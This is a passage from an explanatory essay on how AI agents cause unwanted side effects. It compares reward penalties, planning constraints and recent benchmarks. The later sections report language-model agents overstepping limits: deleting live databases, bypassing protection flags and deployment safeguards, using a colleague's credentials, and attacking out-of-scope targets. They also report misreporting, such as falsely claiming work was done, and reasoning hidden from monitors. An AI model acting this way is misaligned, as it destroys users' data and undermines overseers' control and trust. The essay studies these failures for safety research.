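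*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP there a year later. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. The task reward did not depend on green cells.

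The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same training algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a third agent, penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
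| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP therefore reduced side effects in every task without anyone telling it about green cells. The size of the reduction is less certain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects, rather than 28%, and earned 98% of its reward. In the main comparison, the researchers also tested agents on the levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase with more training levels. With a larger λ, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than one, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

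### Preserving future tasks

Side effects matter partly because people may want something else done afterwards, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from that reason. Their agent earns extra reward for still being able to complete a future task, with every state equally likely to be that task's goal. If the agent breaks the vase, it loses the extra reward for any future task that involves putting flowers in the vase.

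On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi, since a future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated a second agent that has done nothing so far, and gave the real agent full credit for a task if it could complete the task at least as fast as the second agent. The credit is γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the slower agent needs and γ is a number slightly below 1. In a world without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They also proved that in such a world, no behaviour earns more of the extra reward than doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to interfere except for its task.

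In the experiments, the exact method avoided both interference and side effects, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per attempt on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

The same work reversed the 2018 recommendation of the stepwise baseline. If the agent's actions are compared with doing nothing from the beginning, it has a reason to close the door behind it, because the vase would still be intact if it had stayed at home. However, this baseline brings back the risk that the agent will rescue a vase and then let it break. Krakovna and colleagues proposed changing the task reward so that the agent is rewarded in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. In planning terms, this replaces an achievement goal with a maintenance goal.

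They left open how to handle chance events. Suppose a visitor knocks over the vase on 10% of visits. The agent should leave the visitor alone on those visits and avoid breaking the vase itself on the others. To judge its own effects correctly, it would have to know whether the visitor was going to knock over the vase this time, which is hard to find out except in a simulation.

### Learning what people care about

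Impact measures penalize welcome changes along with harmful ones. Shah and colleagues tried to separate them by using the state of a room as evidence of what people want. If an intact vase stands where people often walk, they have probably been avoiding it. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 50% chance of breaking it on each trip across the room. The chance that it survives ten trips is then 1 in 1,024, but it is certain to survive if the person always walks around it.

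Their method considers all the past behaviour that could have led to the present state, and chooses the feature weights that make this state most probable. In one test, a toy train needed batteries, but the robot's reward mentioned only reaching a door. One battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, and delivered the remaining battery. The impact measures in the comparison treated the use of the battery as a side effect to avoid.

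The method failed when the vase stood far from the owner's usual path. The vase would have survived there whether or not the owner cared about it, so the robot could not infer the owner's preference from the intact vase, and broke it. With either of the two impact measures, the robot left this vase intact.

The original method also needed hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned versions of both and applied the method to simulated robots instead of grids. The new program could reproduce a specific movement skill from a single state.

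Another approach is to include other people's interests directly. Alamdari and colleagues add the expected future reward of others to the agent's own, with "caring coefficients" that set how much each counts. Suppose returning a tool takes the agent 3 extra steps and saves the next worker 8. An agent that values the worker's steps as much as its own returns the tool. An agent that values them a quarter as much keeps it, because the 8 steps saved are worth only 2 of its own.

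An agent that receives the others' reward only when it finishes may have a reason never to finish, because that postpones the penalty for harm indefinitely. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a penalty for every step removes this incentive if the agent can always finish and doesn't discount the future. They also offer a version with a starting-state baseline, which penalizes the agent for making others worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for making them better off.

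### How the penalties compare with planning constraints

Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint resembles a penalty with a starting-state baseline, since both compare the result with the world as the agent found it. Their dont-disturb constraint is a hard limit that no reward can outweigh. Krakovna and colleagues considered hard limits too inflexible for a general rule, because a ban on irreversible changes would forbid making an omelette. Weld and Etzioni avoid this problem by protecting only listed conditions, so their agent can protect files and still break eggs. An impact measure doesn't need the list, but it relies on λ and the task reward to let the agent break eggs while discouraging it from breaking the vase.

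Classical planning assumes that only the agent changes the world. If the agent does nothing, nothing changes, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical. Klassen and colleagues make this point about their own method of counting changed facts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called a penalty on distance from the starting state "very naive", but that objection matters much less when only the agent causes change. The SafeLife results fit this explanation. The starting-state penalty kept side effects low in the three tasks where little changed on its own, and failed in the one where new cells kept appearing.

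Taken literally, a restore constraint for the sushi would require the dish to be back on the belt after the customer had eaten it. Weld and Etzioni suggested labelling a constraint "self", which would exempt the customer's actions, but the agent would then have to separate its own changes from everyone else's. An inaction baseline, which their 1994 proposal did not include, is one way to estimate which changes are the agent's.

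Offsetting is much less of a problem for a classical planner. Its goal has to hold when the plan ends, so a plan that rescues the vase and then lets it break doesn't succeed. An agent trained on rewards can still collect its reward this way if the reward arrives at the moment of rescue.

The older constraints also cover some harms that reachability misses. If the pothole robot abandons its steamroller on the road, a penalty on irreversible changes alone would be zero, because the robot could still drive the steamroller away. A restore constraint on the empty road would make the robot try to move it.

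### Earlier work and actual influence

Weld and Etzioni published their constraints 22 years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The reference lists of five later works give some indication of whether researchers built on their work.

| Work | Cites McCarthy and Hayes (1969)? | Cites Weld and Etzioni (1994)? |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Yes, in a footnote on side effects | Yes, among earlier calls for safety research |
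| Krakovna and colleagues, on relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Krakovna and colleagues, on future tasks | Yes | No |
| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* | No, but it cites a 1987 workshop on the frame problem | No |
| Klassen and colleagues, on planning to avoid side effects | No | No |

The papers that cite McCarthy and Hayes do so to acknowledge a resemblance between side effects and the frame problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says only, in a footnote, that the two seem "intuitively" related. None of the reward-based methods uses frame axioms or successor-state axioms.

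Amodei and colleagues mention Weld and Etzioni's paper near the end of their own, as a proposal to formalize Asimov's First Law that focuses mainly on classical planning. In their section on side effects, they don't discuss dont-disturb or restore, but they credit a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong on reduced impact as an earlier informal discussion of the problem.

In 2022, Klassen and colleagues wrote that incomplete objectives seemed to be "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature". They didn't cite the 1994 paper, although it addresses this topic in classical planning. They did cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and said that relative reachability, AUP and future tasks had inspired their work, so the idea came back to planning from reinforcement learning.

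Researchers may have known of earlier work that they did not cite, and ideas also spread through conversation. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, thank Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem, for comments on their 2018 paper. Still, the citations are much stronger evidence that Weld and Etzioni stated the problem early than that their methods shaped the later ones.

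### What recent work has kept

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small worlds. AUP has proved easier to adapt. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but allows any scoring function in place of the auxiliary Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur, so designers no longer have to choose a fixed λ in advance and risk an agent that never moves.

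*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares an agent's performance with a reference value similar to the inaction baseline, to judge how badly the agent has done rather than to restrain it.

Researchers have also applied explicit penalties to agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), such agents do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the share of harmful outcomes among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty covers a harm the researchers had already identified, so it is closer to Weld and Etzioni's listed conditions than to AUP's random tasks.

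The earlier work put the penalty into training. For language-model agents, however, researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, uses the idea behind the grid worlds and SafeLife to test whether agents will use fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions.

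## Do today's language-model agents still make changes nobody asked for?

A language-model agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out with software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. Nobody has to write a goal condition for it. If a user types "take the parcel to the office", the model can read this as one person's request to another, where not mentioning the vase usually means it should stay intact. Its training text contains many examples of what people want left alone, so it seems to have the information that the parcel planner lacked. Developers also train for this directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model launched in September, the training covers "what common sense looks like in agentic environments".

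But a model may know a norm and still not act on it, especially if its training mostly rewards finished tasks. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, report that Moonshot AI found "excessive proactiveness" in its model Kimi K3 and suspects that training on long tasks caused it. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being eager to finish and assuming that actions are allowed unless clearly prohibited. A classical planner likewise allows any change that its goal doesn't rule out.

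An agent can make an unwanted change in three different ways:

- **Foreseen but unconstrained.** The agent expects the change, and no instruction rules it out. The parcel planner breaks the vase in this way.
- **Unforeseen.** The agent doesn't expect the change, because it is wrong about the situation or about what its action does.
- **Ignored constraint.** Someone has explicitly prohibited the change, and the agent makes it anyway. A sound classical planner never does this, because it rejects any plan that breaks a constraint in its model.

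### Tests that check more than the goal

Many tests of agents check only whether the final state satisfies the request, just as a planner's goal test does. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a second check. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers specify the goal and the changes that the user has authorized. A program then collects the set W of changes that the agent made. The unauthorized changes are

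W \ (A₁ ∪ A₂),

where A₁ contains the changes that the request authorizes and A₂ a few routine bookkeeping changes. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints allowed everything except what someone had listed, whereas this rule forbids everything except what someone has listed.

In one task, the user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage that also has an internal ticket. If the agent sends the reply and also comments on the ticket, it achieves the goal but makes an unauthorized change.

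Eleven models attempted every task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2%. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. This figure includes runs from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent was supposed to ask before doing anything in these tasks, and their goal was empty, so every run achieved it. Excluding these tasks lowers the figure to 4.1%.

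A model's success rate is a poor indicator of how often it makes unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The benchmark counts changes made without permission, whether or not they cause harm, and some users would welcome the comment on the ticket. If we count only unauthorized changes that people outside the organization could see, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

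Coding agents still make changes nobody asked for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks and changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. Many of these changes are minor. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) describes more serious cases, which it calls "harmful success", in which an agent completes the task and causes unintended harm in the same run. The user may not look for the damage because the task appears to have succeeded.

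Models often recognize artificial tests, so Lim and Neo built a more realistic one from 100 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They cut each session off partway through and had the model under test continue the work, while another language model played the user and simulated the computer's responses. In one scenario, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. DeepSeek answered one question about feasibility with "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Some edits affected only comments or documentation.

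### What happens when the user states the limit

If agents overstep mainly because nobody has told them the limits, stating the limits should help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 76 coding scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one included a paragraph saying what the user consented to. In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, but a third, .env.old, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four coding products given this task deleted .env.old.

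Lim and Neo ran a similar comparison with a write-protected file that the agent needed to edit. In the second version, the project's instructions prohibited editing such files or changing their permissions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It recorded how often Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to get malicious code into someone else's software project.

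| Test | Model | Overstepped, limit not stated | Overstepped, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding scenarios | GLM-4.6 | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Coding scenarios | MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.1% | 3.9% |
| Coding scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 3.9% |
| Write-protected file | GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87–94% | 0% |
| Write-protected file | Kimi K3 | 87–94% | 13% |
| Security exercise | GPT-6 Astra | 12.0% | 0.4% |

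Stating the limit prevented most of the overstepping in every test, so most of it is the old problem of unconstrained side effects. But the size of the effect depends on the test. Qu and colleagues found that a consent statement lowered GLM-4.6's rate of overstepping by only 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios with more varied wording.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every case in which no limit was stated. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra found a flag that someone had set to protect the file, correctly identified it, removed it and continued without telling the user. In another scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro found a colleague's login details after its own had failed. It wrote that switching accounts "might be risky", but switched anyway. In the security exercises, Astra often reasoned about which targets were in scope, but still often attacked targets that weren't. It also often raised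 the possibility that the exercise was simulated, so its behaviour on real systems might differ.

In the remaining failures, such as Kimi K3's 13%, the agent ignored a constraint. In one of these runs, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule about protected files and wrote, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it". In another, it made the file writable, reread the rule, left the file's contents alone and put the new code in a different file. A sound planner would not have changed the permissions, because doing so broke the rule. It might still have put the code elsewhere, because the rule covered only the protected file. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could similarly have satisfied its constraint by copying an empty file over a document.

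### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI tests its models in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software. The tasks are deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but each can be done safely. The table gives the share of runs with a bad outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or lost data. A confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user.

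| Model | Without confirmation policy | With confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs and Astra in none. This is good evidence that training can reduce the problem considerably. In another test, a warning such as "access denied" appeared partway through a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

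These tests are harder than everyday work. To estimate how the models would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI had each model redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with simulated tools. A monitoring program flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 flagged actions.

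In one flagged case, the user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the user wanted to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in it, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's cases than of Sol's.

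Anthropic also reports this kind of behaviour, writing in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". The company uses "reckless" for ignoring either common-sense or explicitly stated limits, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier model. The word therefore covers both side effects that nobody explicitly ruled out and violations of explicit constraints. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions were flagged for such actions, and found that the actions served the user's task rather than any independent goal of the model. The two companies count different things, so their rates aren't comparable.

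### Accidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database and destroyed more than 1,200 records. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur using it, wrote at the time that the agent had ignored a code freeze and his instruction to change nothing without permission.

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, erased the live database of the company PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds, Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. PocketOS lost three months of customer data. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Claude, while many people online blamed him, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. The deletion required no human confirmation, and it also erased the backup, which was on the same storage volume.

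The agent probably didn't foresee the loss of the backup. Deleting a volume deletes whatever is on it, just as the spoon moves with the cup. It is less clear whether the agent knew it was deleting live data. Its apology doesn't settle this, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whatever led to the action. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, likewise argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

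Two later accidents are clearer examples of unforeseen effects. Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test database and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data. The agent was wrong about the present situation, like a planner with a false fact in its initial state. In the other accident, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a mistake in handling Windows junctions. A junction makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another folder, so a program that empties the second folder can also delete files from the first.

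Sometimes people give the agent false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

An agent that knows what people want can still cause effects it didn't foresee. Someone who cares a great deal about a live database may delete it if they mistake it for a test copy. Checking which database it is would help, and so would treating uncertain facts as unknown, as the designers of the Internet Softbot did in the 1990s.

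*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of file-system accidents and exploits involving agents. The agents wrote to or overwrote files in 44% of the reports, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. The reports show what kinds of damage occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause it.

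### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its core is a chain of command that determines which instructions apply and also covers instructions that leave things out. OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in such details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but not as a complete statement of it. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly assumed that a stated goal is only part of the real one.

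In its equivalent, the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect preferences that users leave unstated, for example by not switching to a different programming language. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Anthropic asks Claude to "behave as if the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test. That advice would also help a model whose instructions wrongly say that it is in a simulation.

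### Safeguards old and new

Weld and Etzioni's planner had four repairs, but asking the user was not one of them. The closest early precedent for asking is the warnings Luria's KIP passed on to the user.

In a study of 115 SABENCH tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models, but also lowered their success rates by 13–17 percentage points. The coding product an agent runs in also affects how often it oversteps. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code with permission checks disabled, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Across the models they tested, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), so asking doesn't always reduce success. However, the overstepping rates for OpenHands exclude runs that timed out.

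Making a backup is like the repair that Weld and Etzioni called evading, in which the softbot copies a file to tape before deleting it. At PocketOS, one action deleted both the data and the backup. A planner with a complete description of that action would have had to store a copy elsewhere first or refuse to delete the volume. If the description had listed only the loss of the original data, the planner would have relied on the backup and gone ahead.

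The restore constraint corresponds to undoing a change, which works well for edited files if the system keeps earlier versions. But nobody can undo a leak once someone has read the secret, so an agent needs a dont-disturb constraint for secrets.

A sandbox limits which files and systems an agent can reach. In planning terms, the designer removes actions from the set A instead of checking each one. If the sandbox works, the agent can do no damage outside it, whatever its beliefs or goals. A tight sandbox is inconvenient, because agents often have legitimate reasons to use files outside a project, such as a user's settings. But wider access can be worse, as when an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

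OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a check called Auto-review that resembles refusing an action. A second model examines certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. Unlike a planner, a language model may try to get around the refusal. In tests that began just after Auto-review had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs, usually by trying something very similar to the blocked command, while Astra never did.

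### Combining a language model with a planner

Another option is to have a language model write the goal and constraints, and have a planner find a plan that satisfies them. Luria had to enter each of KIP's concerns by hand, but a language model can suggest concerns for a task that no designer has prepared for. The planner will not ignore any constraint it is given.

If the language model translates "take the parcel to the office" literally, the goal is parcel-in-office, which still leaves the vase unprotected. The model also has to restrict side effects. It could add the constraint (always vase-intact), or it could list the permitted changes, as SABENCH does. If the list permits only changes in where the robot and the parcel are, the planner rejects the route that would break the vase, and nobody has to think of the vase in advance.

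This still requires the planning model to have a fluent for the vase and a correct description of the action of going straight across. If a language model also writes the planning model, tests like those of Oswald and colleagues may not reveal that the fluent or the correct description is missing.

A list of permitted changes also depends on what a request permits, and people sometimes disagree about that. Three people who had not designed SABENCH reviewed a sample of changes that agents had made. The benchmark's verdict matched theirs for 72 of the 78 changes on which a clear majority of them agreed. They reached no majority on some other changes, so even a perfect translator would not have had a single right answer to give the planner in those cases.
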